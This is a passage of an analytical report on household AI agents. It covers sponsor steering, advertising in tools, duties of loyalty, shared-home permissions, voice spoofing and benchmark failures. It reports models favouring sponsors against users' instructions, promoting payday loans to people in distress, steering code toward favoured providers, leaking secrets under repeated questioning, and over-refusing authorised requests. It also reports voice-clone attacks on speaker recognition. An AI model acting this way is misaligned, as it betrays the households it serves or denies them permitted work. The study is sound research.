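Training a model to obey its system prompt protects the adults' rules from a visitor, but if the maker writes the system prompt, it also protects a sponsor's instruction from the adults. Maier and colleagues saw a hint of this in gpt-oss-120b, which follows instructions well. When users told the models to disregard any sponsorship instruction, gpt-oss-120b still chose the sponsor in 13% of trials, more than any other model they tested.

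### Who pays more, and are people fooled?

Wu and colleagues also examined how a model trades the customer's interest against the company's. They modelled the chance that it recommends the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The constant α is the model's baseline bias towards the sponsor, while β and γ are the weights it gives to the customer's money and the company's. A $700 price difference is more than everything a customer with $500 has, but only 0.35% of the wealth of a customer with $200,000.

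Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed how often GPT-3.5 made sponsored recommendations, but raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points. A household agent may know far more about a family's wealth than a booking site does, because it can see the family's emails, purchases and appliances, and the family could pay more because the agent knows they can afford to.

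An agent could also steer poorer households toward payday loans. In another test, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The ten open models named such a lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 trials. That count included replies that warned against the loans, though a manual check of 30 replies suggested that these were rare. Lenders would have reason to advertise through an agent that knows a family is behind on its energy bill.

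Steering also works on people. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a selection where a fifth were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when they talked to a language model and 22.4% of the time with ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering. It is less clear whether this harmed them, because *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that the experiments found no significant difference in people's willingness to keep the book rather than take a dollar.

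Liu's own experiment used small models but no people. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote sales messages for holidays, and a second model played the customer. Each simulated customer considered the same offer with a sales message and with a plain description. When a 14-billion-parameter model played the customer, the sales message raised the acceptance rate by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 more acceptances among 143 pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 3.5 points, or five acceptances, which could have been chance, although a run with 270 pairs gave a similar and statistically significant result. Liu chose customers who were already close to accepting, so the average customer would probably be harder to persuade.

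None of these experiments involved household appliances, and a sponsor gains nothing when the agent switches on the hall light. The results matter when the agent recommends a repair, orders supplies or compares energy tariffs. A model can also favour a company that hasn't paid anyone. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that language models sometimes rewrote a user's program to use services from a provider they favoured, without being asked. An adult who asks the agent for a heating schedule could get one that depends on an outside weather service.

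### Advertisements in the tools

When an agent uses an outside tool to look up a replacement oven part, the tool's operator may earn money from the answer. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertising on public servers that offer such tools through MCP. Of 101,363 servers that anyone could query, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of it. The true share may be higher, since many other servers require a login.

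The advertisements were rare but poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 that Pouryousef and colleagues examined carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links had hidden destinations. The labelling didn't improve when the user wanted to buy. The advertisements also changed with the user's purpose. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the number of shared advertisements divided by the number of distinct advertisements across both. The overlap was 0.94 when they repeated a query, and it fell by 0.40 when they kept the subject but changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy the product.

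One proposal is for each result to carry separate fields for its sponsor, the reason it was selected and the link's destination. Ordinary software would show these fields to the user, whatever the model wrote. A hub could also sort the offers by price or delivery date itself, which would leave the model less room to favour anyone. These measures work only if the operator fills in the fields honestly, though software can catch some false entries by comparing them with the links.

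### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests before their own. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, want AI agents to meet a similar standard. The lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the aim of their joint project as agents that act in the consumer's best interests even when money or identity is involved. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* includes resisting hidden kickbacks in this. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sent people to the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, but attending did not commit them to anything.

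Genasci Smith and colleagues want a law that places the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. The software itself couldn't bear it, since it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They set out four obligations:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
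- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- obtain the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

Some argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because the user of an agent often can't see the options it rejected. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) adds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody suffers harm. On that view, a hub maker that secretly takes a fee from a repair firm has breached its duty of loyalty to the family, even if the firm does a good job at a fair price.

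Their proposal is deliberately narrow and would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance. It probably wouldn't cover home hubs at first, although a hub may control an oven and a front door.

The "best interests" standard may be too vague. For an oven, it could mean the cheapest repair, the quickest or the one that makes the oven last longest. Greenwood (2026) argues in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the Stanford project, that a contract can specify the required behaviour instead. One term would forbid recommendations influenced by a seller's payment unless the agent discloses the payment. The owner's spending limits and approved sellers go in a separate file, and a set of tests checks whether the agent obeys the contract and the file.

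Greenwood tested this method on GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, with 47 scenarios. The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In many of its failures, it was too cautious and refused requests that the owner had authorised. Only three scenarios tested whether it would resist sellers' payments, and it passed that test each time. The method answers the objection of vagueness quite well, but the results are weak evidence that a model can resist a sponsor. The sample term also permits paid recommendations if the agent discloses them, a weaker rule than Genasci Smith and colleagues want.

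A maker sells a hub once but has to supply updates for years, and advertising can cover that cost. Greenwood instead proposes a paid "agency-grade" service that is loyal to the household. Companies that sell software to law firms already accept limited duties of this kind, because lawyers couldn't otherwise trust them with confidential material. If advertising and referral fees earned a hub maker £12 a year from each home, a loyal version would need to cost about £1 a month more to replace that income. Many families might pay that, but poorer ones could be left with the version funded by advertising and referrals.

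People will also pay for loyalty only if they can recognise it. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes efforts to create market pressure for loyal agents, including a pledge by companies to act as fiduciaries. So far, the large providers give buyers little choice on loyalty. In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none committed the provider to a duty of loyalty.

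**Can anyone check?** Commercial steering is easier to audit than a secret loyalty, because the likely beneficiaries are known. An auditor can run the same household requests with and without a sponsor's instruction and compare the recommendations. For a difference of d between two rates near 50%, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The numbers in brackets give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To find a shift of five percentage points (d = 0.05), the auditor needs about 1,570 conversations per group. At ten seconds per conversation, a small hub could finish both groups in under nine hours.

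The auditor also needs to see the system prompt, because a maker can change it without touching the weights. The attested hash should therefore cover both. The hash can't cover a ranking that happens on a shop's server, so a regulator would need access to contracts and payment records to check for steering there. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits could stop such steering, because each customer loses little and usually doesn't know it.

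### A utility that turns down the heating

Some steering by a company can benefit the household. Suppose the example home has an electric boiler, and the utility offers the adults £60 each winter to let it turn the boiler off for two hours at peak times, up to 20 times. The utility avoids buying expensive electricity, and the family earns at least £3 each time. The family's gain is mostly the payment, because the boiler later uses more electricity to reheat the house.

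How cold the house gets depends on its insulation. A simple model of cooling is

T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the boiler stopped and τ is a measure of how slowly the house loses heat. Suppose it is 20 degrees inside and 2 degrees outside. In a well-insulated house with τ = 40 hours, the temperature falls to 19.1 degrees after two hours, which most people would barely notice. In a draughty house with τ = 15 hours, it falls to 17.8. The same contract is a good deal for one family and an unpleasant evening for another.

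The household gets cold when the utility interrupts the heating, so the limits should be on the hub or the thermostat, where the household controls them. If the adults set a minimum of 18 degrees, the hub in the draughty house can calculate that the house would cool to that temperature in about an hour and 45 minutes. The hub can then accept a shorter interruption or refuse. It should also switch the boiler back on if the measured temperature reaches 18 sooner, since the calculation may be wrong.

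To keep the agent on the owners' side, the arrangement needs:

- **Consent.** An adult agrees to this scheme in particular, after seeing the payment, the maximum number of interruptions and any fee that the hub maker earns for signing the family up. Accepting the hub's general terms doesn't count, and leaving is as easy as joining.
- **Limits.** The utility can request a lower temperature for a stated time and nothing else. Software outside the model enforces the minimum temperature, and the adults can exclude days when somebody is ill or a baby is staying.
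- **Override.** Turning the dial on the wall restores the heating at once, without a reason or an internet connection. The family loses the £3 for that evening and pays no further penalty.
- **Little data.** The utility learns whether the boiler took part and how much electricity the home used. It doesn't need motion-sensor records or the family's calendar.

The override matters most when the utility least wants people to use it. In August 2022, Xcel Energy left about 22,000 Colorado customers unable to adjust their thermostats for hours during an energy emergency. The customers had joined a scheme that paid them to let the company limit their air conditioning, and they had been able to opt out on earlier occasions. Households can't rely on an override that the utility can suspend. The suggestions in Matter 1.6 are a better model because the thermostat can reject them.

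The language model has a small role here. It can explain an offer or tell the family why the hall is cooler than usual, but it shouldn't negotiate the minimum temperature, because a persuasive message from the utility could then change that limit.

### What the law requires

European and British law regulates the security of home devices in some detail, and European law also covers access to data and compensation for damage. None of the laws below creates a general duty to keep an agent loyal to its owner.

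| Law | Main dates | Covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847 | Reporting of exploited flaws since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Security | A secure hub may still favour the maker's partners |
| EU Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854 | Applies since 12 September 2025; design duties for products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 | Access to data | No right to a local mode or to neutral recommendations |
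| Revised EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Liability for injury, damaged property and lost data | No compensation for a merely overpriced purchase |
| EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 | Bans on certain practices since 2 February 2025 | Some manipulation, plus safety duties for high-risk systems | Ordinary commercial steering rarely causes the "significant harm" that the ban requires |
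| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, with its 2023 regulations | In force since 29 April 2024 | Security | No minimum period of updates, and no limit on what an update may change |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Federal Communications Commission adopted the rules in March 2024 | Security | Voluntary, and no test of loyalty |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing unwanted updates, because it requires makers to deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. An owner could then fix a flaw in the refrigerator without accepting advertisements. The Act also requires makers to support a product for at least five years, unless people normally use it for less time, and it requires stricter checks for products such as smart-home assistants and smart locks. The less demanding British rules ban universal default passwords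 and require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

The Data Act gives the adults a right to the data their boiler produces and lets them pass it to an independent repair firm, which weakens an appliance maker's control over repairs. The maker also needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data from the product, but that contract may be part of the terms people accept during set-up.

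The maker's liability depends on the kind of loss. If a faulty update makes the agent leave the oven on and the kitchen burns, the maker can be liable even though the update came after the sale, because the revised directive treats software as a product. If the agent recommends a repair for £180 when another firm would charge £120, the family loses £60, which the directive does not cover.

The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A £60 overcharge is very unlikely to count as significant harm. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to systems for listed high-risk uses, which usually don't include ordinary household agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues see the same gap in US state laws, which are also based on predefined lists of harms.

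In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for disclosure of payments that could affect a recommendation's credibility. The commission's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would go further by forbidding an agent's provider to benefit at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

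## Whose orders count when several people share the home?

An agent can obey its owner perfectly and still harm someone who lives with them. It may also be unclear who the owner is. Suppose an elderly woman rents a flat. Her son set up the hub and holds the account, her daughter pays the electricity bill, and a carer comes most mornings. The carer asks for 22 degrees because the woman is cold, but the son has capped the heating at 18 from another city. A rule to "serve the owner" doesn't settle whether the agent should obey the tenant, the account holder, the bill payer or the carer.

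In most products, the account determines whose orders count. *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) notes that one family member often buys a device and links it to a personal account, though the whole home uses it. Most devices at the time gave everyone else either complete access or none. Both adults in the example home are owners, but if only one installed the hub, the other may not have the administrator password.

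### What residents want from shared control

The most detailed survey, *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018), predates language-model assistants. It covered 425 people in the United States and 22 actions, such as playing music or deleting a lock's records. Each participant considered one action and decided whether each of six kinds of people should be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

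Averaged over the actions, 93.5% of respondents would always allow a spouse to perform them. The figure was 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Answers also differed between actions on the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% would never let the other person play music, while 59.7% would never let them order things online. Respondents were strictest about the lock's records, which 76.8% would never let anybody else delete.

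A third of participants would never let a babysitter watch live video, and 57.1% would never let a visiting relative do so. Fewer refused the babysitter because a babysitter needs the video to look after the child. For 43.6% of participants, permission depended on who else was nearby. Some would allow more when they were there to supervise, while others would allow less then because the person could ask them instead.

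These answers make a good starting point for a maker's default settings, though only about 19 people answered for each action. The survey also asked people to assign permissions in their own homes, so it records what the person in charge wants and not what the babysitter or the eight-year-old wants. Participants said they trusted their spouses and thought married people should be equal. A default based on that trust suits most couples but doesn't protect someone whose partner is dangerous.

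Later researchers let people try shared controls. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, gave seven households an app for a month. The app could restrict control by location, require supervision and notify residents of what others had done. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) describes a shared home agent designed with its prospective users, one of whom wanted settings that a sister couldn't change. The prototype scored 4.2 out of 5 for satisfaction with 36 people, but that score doesn't measure how it would handle a serious dispute.

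### Can a language model keep several people apart?

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on orders from several people at once. In the office setting it used, a chief executive and an engineer might give conflicting instructions. The prompt stated each person's level of authority and labelled who had said what.

Among the small models, Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 out of 100 for choosing which requests to accept, but it carried out the right requests correctly only 57.9% of the time. Llama-3-8B scored 14.8 and 29.8% on the same two measures. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at choosing, scored 97.3 and 93.4%.

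Models also got worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A teenager who keeps asking what is in a parent's calendar may therefore eventually succeed, even if the agent refuses at first. Yang and colleagues argue for checking permissions outside the model, which the results for small models make more urgent on a hub. They also warn against copying their fixed ranking of people into real products, where authority should come from an explicit policy that users can contest.

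A home agent has an additional problem, because nobody labels the speakers for it.

### Who is speaking?

To recognise a resident, software converts a recording of the voice into a list of numbers. It makes a profile for each resident by averaging the lists from several recordings. When somebody speaks, it compares the new list with every profile:

s = max over residents k of cos(e, cₖ)

Here e is the list for the new recording, cₖ is the profile of resident k, and the cosine measures how closely they match. If s reaches a threshold, the software accepts the best match. Otherwise it treats the speaker as a guest. A higher threshold keeps out more guests but also rejects more residents. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrongly accepting a guest and wrongly rejecting a resident are equally common.

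Enrolling more people makes guests harder to reject, since a guest's voice has more profiles to resemble. In *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021), Tan, Yang and colleagues at Amazon simulated households using two-second clips. With four similar voices, the equal error rate was 4.41%, and it fell to 1.65% after they trained a small extra model for each household. At that rate, a family that gives ten spoken commands a day would have one rejected or attributed to the wrong person about every six days.

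*HyVox* (2026) runs speaker recognition on a low-power chip. In simulated households, its equal error rate was 3.8% with two people enrolled, 7.3% with ten and 10.0% with twenty. These are good results for such a small device, but the speakers were reading aloud and the system needed nine seconds of speech to make its first decision. According to *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (2022), home devices have to work with one or two seconds, about as long as it takes to say "unlock the front door".

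Cloned voices are a much bigger problem for a lock. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each. Their recogniser, set to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning program. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports that a recogniser with an equal error rate of 1.0% accepted 51.7% of imitations made with another method.

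Software that detects fake speech is much less reliable against voice-cloning programs it wasn't trained on. The detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an error rate of 0.83% on the programs it was trained on and 24.84% on eight others. They don't describe playing the cloned speech through a loudspeaker in a room, which might make the attack harder. But a former partner probably has hours of recordings, and a child can record a parent and play it back without any cloning program.

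Google warns users of its Voice Match feature that somebody with a similar voice might be able to send email or view a calendar. Other evidence of identity also has weaknesses, so the hub should ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. One reasonable arrangement for the example home is:

| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spoken request, with no match | Somebody is within earshot | The speaker may be outside an open window | Lights and music |
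| A matching voice | The speaker sounds like a resident | Similar voices, recordings and clones | Personal playlists, and heating within agreed limits |
| A phone on the home network | The phone is in the house | Its owner may have left it behind | A guess about who is home |
| Approval on an unlocked phone | Somebody who can unlock it agreed | A partner may know the passcode | Unlocking doors, purchases and camera settings |
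| A PIN typed on the appliance | Somebody knows the code | People share codes or watch others type them | The lock and the oven |

Phones are awkward for visitors, as He and colleagues point out, because the visitor has to install an app and the owner has to approve it. This is another reason to give the cleaner her own code. The lock also needs a mechanical key or another reliable fallback, since residents will sometimes fail a check. None of this evidence shows that a person agreed freely, since a frightened partner can approve a request with a genuine fingerprint.

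### When the account holder is the danger

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour that unreasonably interferes with another person's free will and liberty. Monitoring their movements is a common example. A partner who holds the hub's account can turn the heating down from work, watch the hall camera, change the entry codes, or use the lock's records to question the other adult about when she went out.

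A California Senate fact sheet describes domestic violence survivors who lose control of doors, cameras, speakers, thermostats and lights, sometimes after the abuser has moved out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) cites a finding that 97% of domestic violence programmes report abusers misusing technology. That figure is a share of programmes rather than victims and includes phones and social media, so it doesn't measure how often people misuse home devices.

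A language model could make this abuse easier. Instead of searching through sensor records, an account holder could ask, "Was anybody at home between two and four?" Defences against outsiders don't help, because the request comes from a fully trusted user. An agent that is well aligned in the sense of doing exactly what its owner asks would help the abuser.

Fixed protections that apply to everyone are more dependable than training the agent to notice abuse and refuse to help. A small model that hears only short commands can't reliably tell whether someone who turns down the heating every afternoon is being cruel or thrifty. An accusation could damage an innocent family or provoke a real abuser, and the account holder can usually replace a model that refuses. Fixed protections still won't stop an abuser who stays within them.

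A visible log is one such protection. Every adult resident could see, for example, that somebody's phone set the heating to 14 degrees at 18:40, and no account could delete the entry. This matches what people told He and colleagues about lock records. But a log of movements helps the abuser, so the hub could keep commands for months and automatically erase motion and door records after a week, which leaves time to investigate a burglary.

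No account should be able to block certain actions. The front door should always open by hand from the inside, and the microphone should have a physical off switch. The wall dial that overrides the utility should also override the account holder, up to a reasonable temperature, say 19 degrees. The bill payer may fairly object to a resident who heats the house to 26 with the windows open, so the account could set a maximum, but not one below 19. These limits should be built into the appliances, like the oven's thermal cut-out, so that the account holder can't easily change them.

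Somebody who leaves an abuser, or makes one leave, also needs a safe way to end the abuser's access. California's Senate Bill 50, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives survivors one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. A survivor sends the device company evidence of abuse, such as a police report or a signed statement from a social worker. A conviction isn't required. Within two business days, the company has to cut off the abuser's access or explain how to reset the device without a password. It must not charge for this, ask for the account holder's permission, or notify the abuser.

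The survivor must also show exclusive legal possession or control of the device, so the law does little for someone who still lives with the abuser. Running the agent on a local hub protects a family from the provider, but it may also leave the survivor with no company to ask for help, since the abuser may be the only administrator.

A reset button on the hub would solve this but create another risk, because the cleaner or a burglar could press it. The reset should therefore erase the accounts and stored records without unlocking anything. The abuser will notice when the app stops working, even if nobody notifies him, so the survivor needs to be able to choose when the reset happens.

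### One camera, two orders

Nina and Tom are the adults in the example home. Nina is at home and has switched off the hall camera. Tom, who holds the account, is at work and asks the agent to switch it back on.

Under a rule based on ownership, Tom gets his way because he set up the hub. If both adults count as owners, the rule doesn't settle the dispute, and they may keep switching the camera on and off. A rule based on who is affected favours Nina, since the camera films her. A consent rule keeps the camera off until both agree. The agent could also ask Nina before it acts.

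| Rule | Nina is home alone | Both adults are out | Nina wants a record of Tom's threats, but he has switched the camera off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | On | On | Off |
| Person affected | Off | On | No answer, because both are in view |
| Consent of both | Off | Off until Nina agrees | Off |
| Asking | Nina decides | Nina decides by phone | Tom decides, and learns what she wants |

Asking works well for couples who get on. *SHACR* (2026), the conflict-finding system mentioned earlier, uses a language model to explain each conflict but doesn't let it make changes without a user's approval. With two users, the design also has to specify whose approval counts. Asking is risky for a couple like the one in the last column, because Nina may say yes to every request Tom sends if she is afraid of him.

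Agreeing in advance puts less pressure on either person. In one scenario from *MAP* (2025), a study of language-model agents for groups, roommates have agreed on 70 degrees Fahrenheit as their normal temperature. In another, a care robot must settle conflicts in alphabetical order of the residents' names. This rule is predictable, but it would always favour Nina over Tom.

For a camera inside the house, the wishes of the person being recorded should come first. Anybody at home could switch it off. Nobody could switch it on remotely while a resident was there, but either adult could do so once both had left. In a study by He and colleagues, 81% of those asked about live video said that the camera's location would affect whom they allowed to watch, which gives some support for treating indoor cameras differently. A shutter that Nina can close by hand would enforce her choice even if Tom changed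 the software.

One drawback of this rule is that the hub has to estimate whether anybody is home. If the motion sensor detects somebody while both phones are away, the hub can't distinguish a burglar from the cleaner. When unsure, it should refuse to turn the camera on, so the adults would have to remember to turn it on as they leave. The rule also doesn't help Nina record Tom's threats. She would need a device he doesn't control to do that.

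The agent should also limit what its reply reveals to Tom. If it says "Nina switched the camera off", he learns that she is at home and that she refused. "The hall camera isn't available remotely at the moment" reveals less, though he may still guess. It helps if the maker makes the rule the default for every household, because Nina then never has to ask Tom for it.

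## When should it act on its own, and what goes wrong when it does?

A household agent acts on its own whenever no person checks a command before an appliance carries it out. This includes all the automations that run while the family is asleep or out, and most spoken requests, because few people want to approve every command to a lamp. These actions can go wrong even when no burglar, maker or angry partner interferes.

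### Seven causes of failure

| Cause | A case in the example home |
|---|---|
| Misread request | An adult says "Good night, secure the front door", and the model unlocks it |
| Missing device | Somebody asks for air conditioning, which the house doesn't have, and the model turns up the heating |
| Outdated picture of the home | The oven loses its connection while it is on. The hub still lists it as off, and the agent tells the last person to leave that everything is off |
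| Automations that trigger one another | One rule turns on the hall light when the camera detects movement, and another turns it off after a minute. The camera mistakes each change of light for movement, so the light goes on and off all night |
| A goal pursued too far | An adult asks for a lower heating bill and goes away for a week in January. The agent turns off the boiler, and a pipe freezes |
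| Drifting memory | A guest who likes bright rooms stays for five evenings, and the agent then leaves the lights on for the family's film night |
| Loss of power or network | A command to preheat the oven gets stuck during an outage and arrives three hours later, when everybody is out |

The first two cases resemble real model outputs. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) described a home with two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three mishandled the request "Good night, secure the front door." The largest unlocked the door and then locked it again, while the other two wrote malformed commands that could leave the door unlocked all night. When a user asked for air conditioning in a bedroom that had none, the two smaller models set the living-room thermostat to 24 and 26 degrees. A validator would accept both commands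 because the thermostat exists and the temperatures are within its range.

A model gets its information about the home from the hub, and Zhou lists stale records among the main risks of a home server. The hub can request a fresh reading just before an action. If a device doesn't answer, the hub should record its state as unknown, not off.

The light and the camera form a loop of two rules, each sensible alone. A minimum wait between runs would slow the flashing. The prompts that Kasnesis and colleagues published show that Wactorz models write automations in a format with a field for this wait, but the model still has to choose a sensible number. A program that looks for conflicting rules, such as SHACR, would probably miss this loop unless somebody had recorded that the light affects the camera.

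The frozen pipe is harder to prevent with a better-worded request. Suppose each degree of heating costs 50p a day, and the agent weighs that cost against a value assigned to the family's comfort. If that value is 40p a degree, the best plan is to turn the heating off completely. If it is 60p, the best plan is not to cut the heating at all. A small error in the value flips the plan from one extreme to the other. A minimum temperature that the model can't change is much safer than a carefully chosen value for comfort.

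Memory can drift because recent events count for more than old habits. In AdaHome's formula, the weight of a past request halves about every seven days. Suppose the family watches a film with the lights off once a week, and a guest then has them on for five evenings in a row. On the next evening, if all the requests are equally similar, the guest's five weigh 3.74 in total and the family's weigh 0.99, however many years the family's habit goes back. The memory therefore gives a 79% chance that the lights should be on.

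Masood and colleagues' system, Trail, avoids this by storing a preference only when a user states one, such as "my usual brightness is 40%". It keeps each person's preferences separate and can delete them on request. Even so, it got only 75.6% of the requests involving its memory right, compared with 42.5% for a fine-tuned model with the whole conversation in its prompt.

Outages need a simpler remedy, which is to give every command an expiry time after which the oven discards it. The testbed agent described earlier was unreachable for about half a minute, but a home connection can fail for hours.

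### How competent are the models?

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on requests in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some requests were impossible because the home lacked the device or the device lacked the function, and the correct answer was an error message. Others combined up to ten commands. A request counted as a success only if the model got every part right.

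The table shows six of the models. Each cell gives the success rate with instructions alone, then the rate with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Valid, one device | Impossible, one device | Valid, several devices | Impossible, several devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% → 67.0% | 0% → 14.1% | 13.7% → 37.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.1% → 68.1% | 0.6% → 2.4% | 3.3% → 30.6% | 0% → 0% |
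| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.3% → 77.2% | 14.0% → 69.3% | 14.3% → 45.3% | 0% → 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.9% → 82.3% | 11.5% → 35.8% | 19.6% → 51.0% | 1.0% → 6.2% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 46.7% → 74.3% | 79.1% → 87.1% | 13.9% → 45.7% | 0% → 61.9% |
| o3-mini (hosted) | 27.6% → 83.8% | 45.4% → 88.4% | 4.6% → 57.5% | 0% → 64.0% |

The models did worst on impossible commands to several devices. Without examples, 11 of the 13 models failed all 97 of them. The scoring may explain part of this, because each impossible command needs its own error message. A model that refuses the whole sentence once therefore fails, even though it has done nothing dangerous. GPT-4o recognised most single impossible commands, which suggests that its score of zero understates its ability. The scoring doesn't explain the failures of the two smallest models in the table, which rarely refused even single impossible commands without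 examples.

Li and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-7B a lot by fine-tuning it on their own data. It then did better on every type of request than GPT-4o given examples in its prompt, but it still correctly handled fewer than 70% of the valid or partly valid requests that involved several devices.

Shortening the model's prompt worked less well. A search program meant to select only the relevant rooms found nothing useful for about three quarters of single-device requests. An owner who shortens the device list by hand, as Home Assistant recommends, avoids that problem.

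Some newer models do much better on HomeBench's requests for several devices. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* reports scores of 89.9% for grok-4-1, 88.6% for gpt-oss-120b and 37.7% for gemma-2-27b, an older model and the smallest of the six, using a measure that gives partial credit and penalises extra commands. Prompting the models to reason in steps or review their own answers improved only grok-4-1.

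*SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. It checks the final state of the home, including whether the model changed anything it should have left alone. Each model ran in two set-ups, and the table gives results from the one with the higher average.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 69.3% | 76.7% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
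| Ambiguous requests | 72.0% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| Automations | 21.3% | 36.0% | 69.3% | 64.0% |
| Personal memory | 57.0% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of all seven types | 56.5% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

The automation scores are the most worrying for unsupervised use. The small models get most automations wrong, and a badly written automation can repeat its mistake every night, whereas misreading a request to control a lamp causes a single mistake. A person should therefore check each new automation before it runs for the first time.

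Hintermann and Homberger (2025), in *SmartEdge Assistant*, also found that larger models did better. They tested 14 open models, with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, on about 400 household tasks. A small flat was not much easier for the models than a large house. GPT-5 made mistakes too, and Hintermann and Homberger concluded that better tools and more information about the home would help.

Trail changes the design instead of the size. Its 4-billion-parameter model doesn't write commands. It chooses a room from a list, then a device in that room, then an operation, and it can refuse when its confidence is low. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, so "two degrees cooler" at 21 becomes 19. Masood and colleagues compared it with four other systems built on a model of the same size, including AdaHome and Sasha, an older design for vague requests:

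| System | Familiar homes | Changed homes or wording | Information missing, should refuse | Depends on current settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with a prompt | 49.5% | 45.1% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 89.7% | 69.8% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| Sasha's design | 46.3% | 46.3% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| AdaHome's design | 30.6% | 32.9% | 2.0% | 37.5% |
| Trail | 86.2% | 85.3% | 88.5% | 99.5% |

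Fine-tuning gave the best results in familiar homes, but Trail did much better when homes changed, and it took only about 0.17 seconds per request on a workstation graphics card. These results come from simulated homes, and Masood and colleagues designed the changes themselves. Trail got only 68.5% right in completely new homes, and when the user of the four-device home asked for "a bit warmer" at 21 degrees, it chose 26.

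Kasnesis and colleagues used a live installation, which gives a better idea of how failures look to a resident. The system passed 36 of 46 cases with local models throughout and 40 when a large hosted model did everything. Most of the gap came from automations and other longer-running tasks, where the local system passed 12 of 20 and the hosted one 15. On single commands and refusals, the local system passed 24 of 26 and the hosted one 25.

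Some of these failures were silent. In two cases, an automation had to count or average recent events, but a bug in the surrounding software gave it an empty list every time, so it ran normally but always read zero. An automation like this might be meant to warn that the front door has been open for ten minutes. The hosted system failed more visibly. Its user wanted the living-room lights to come on when the door opened, but the room had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the house.

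### Seventeen scenes and one real fall

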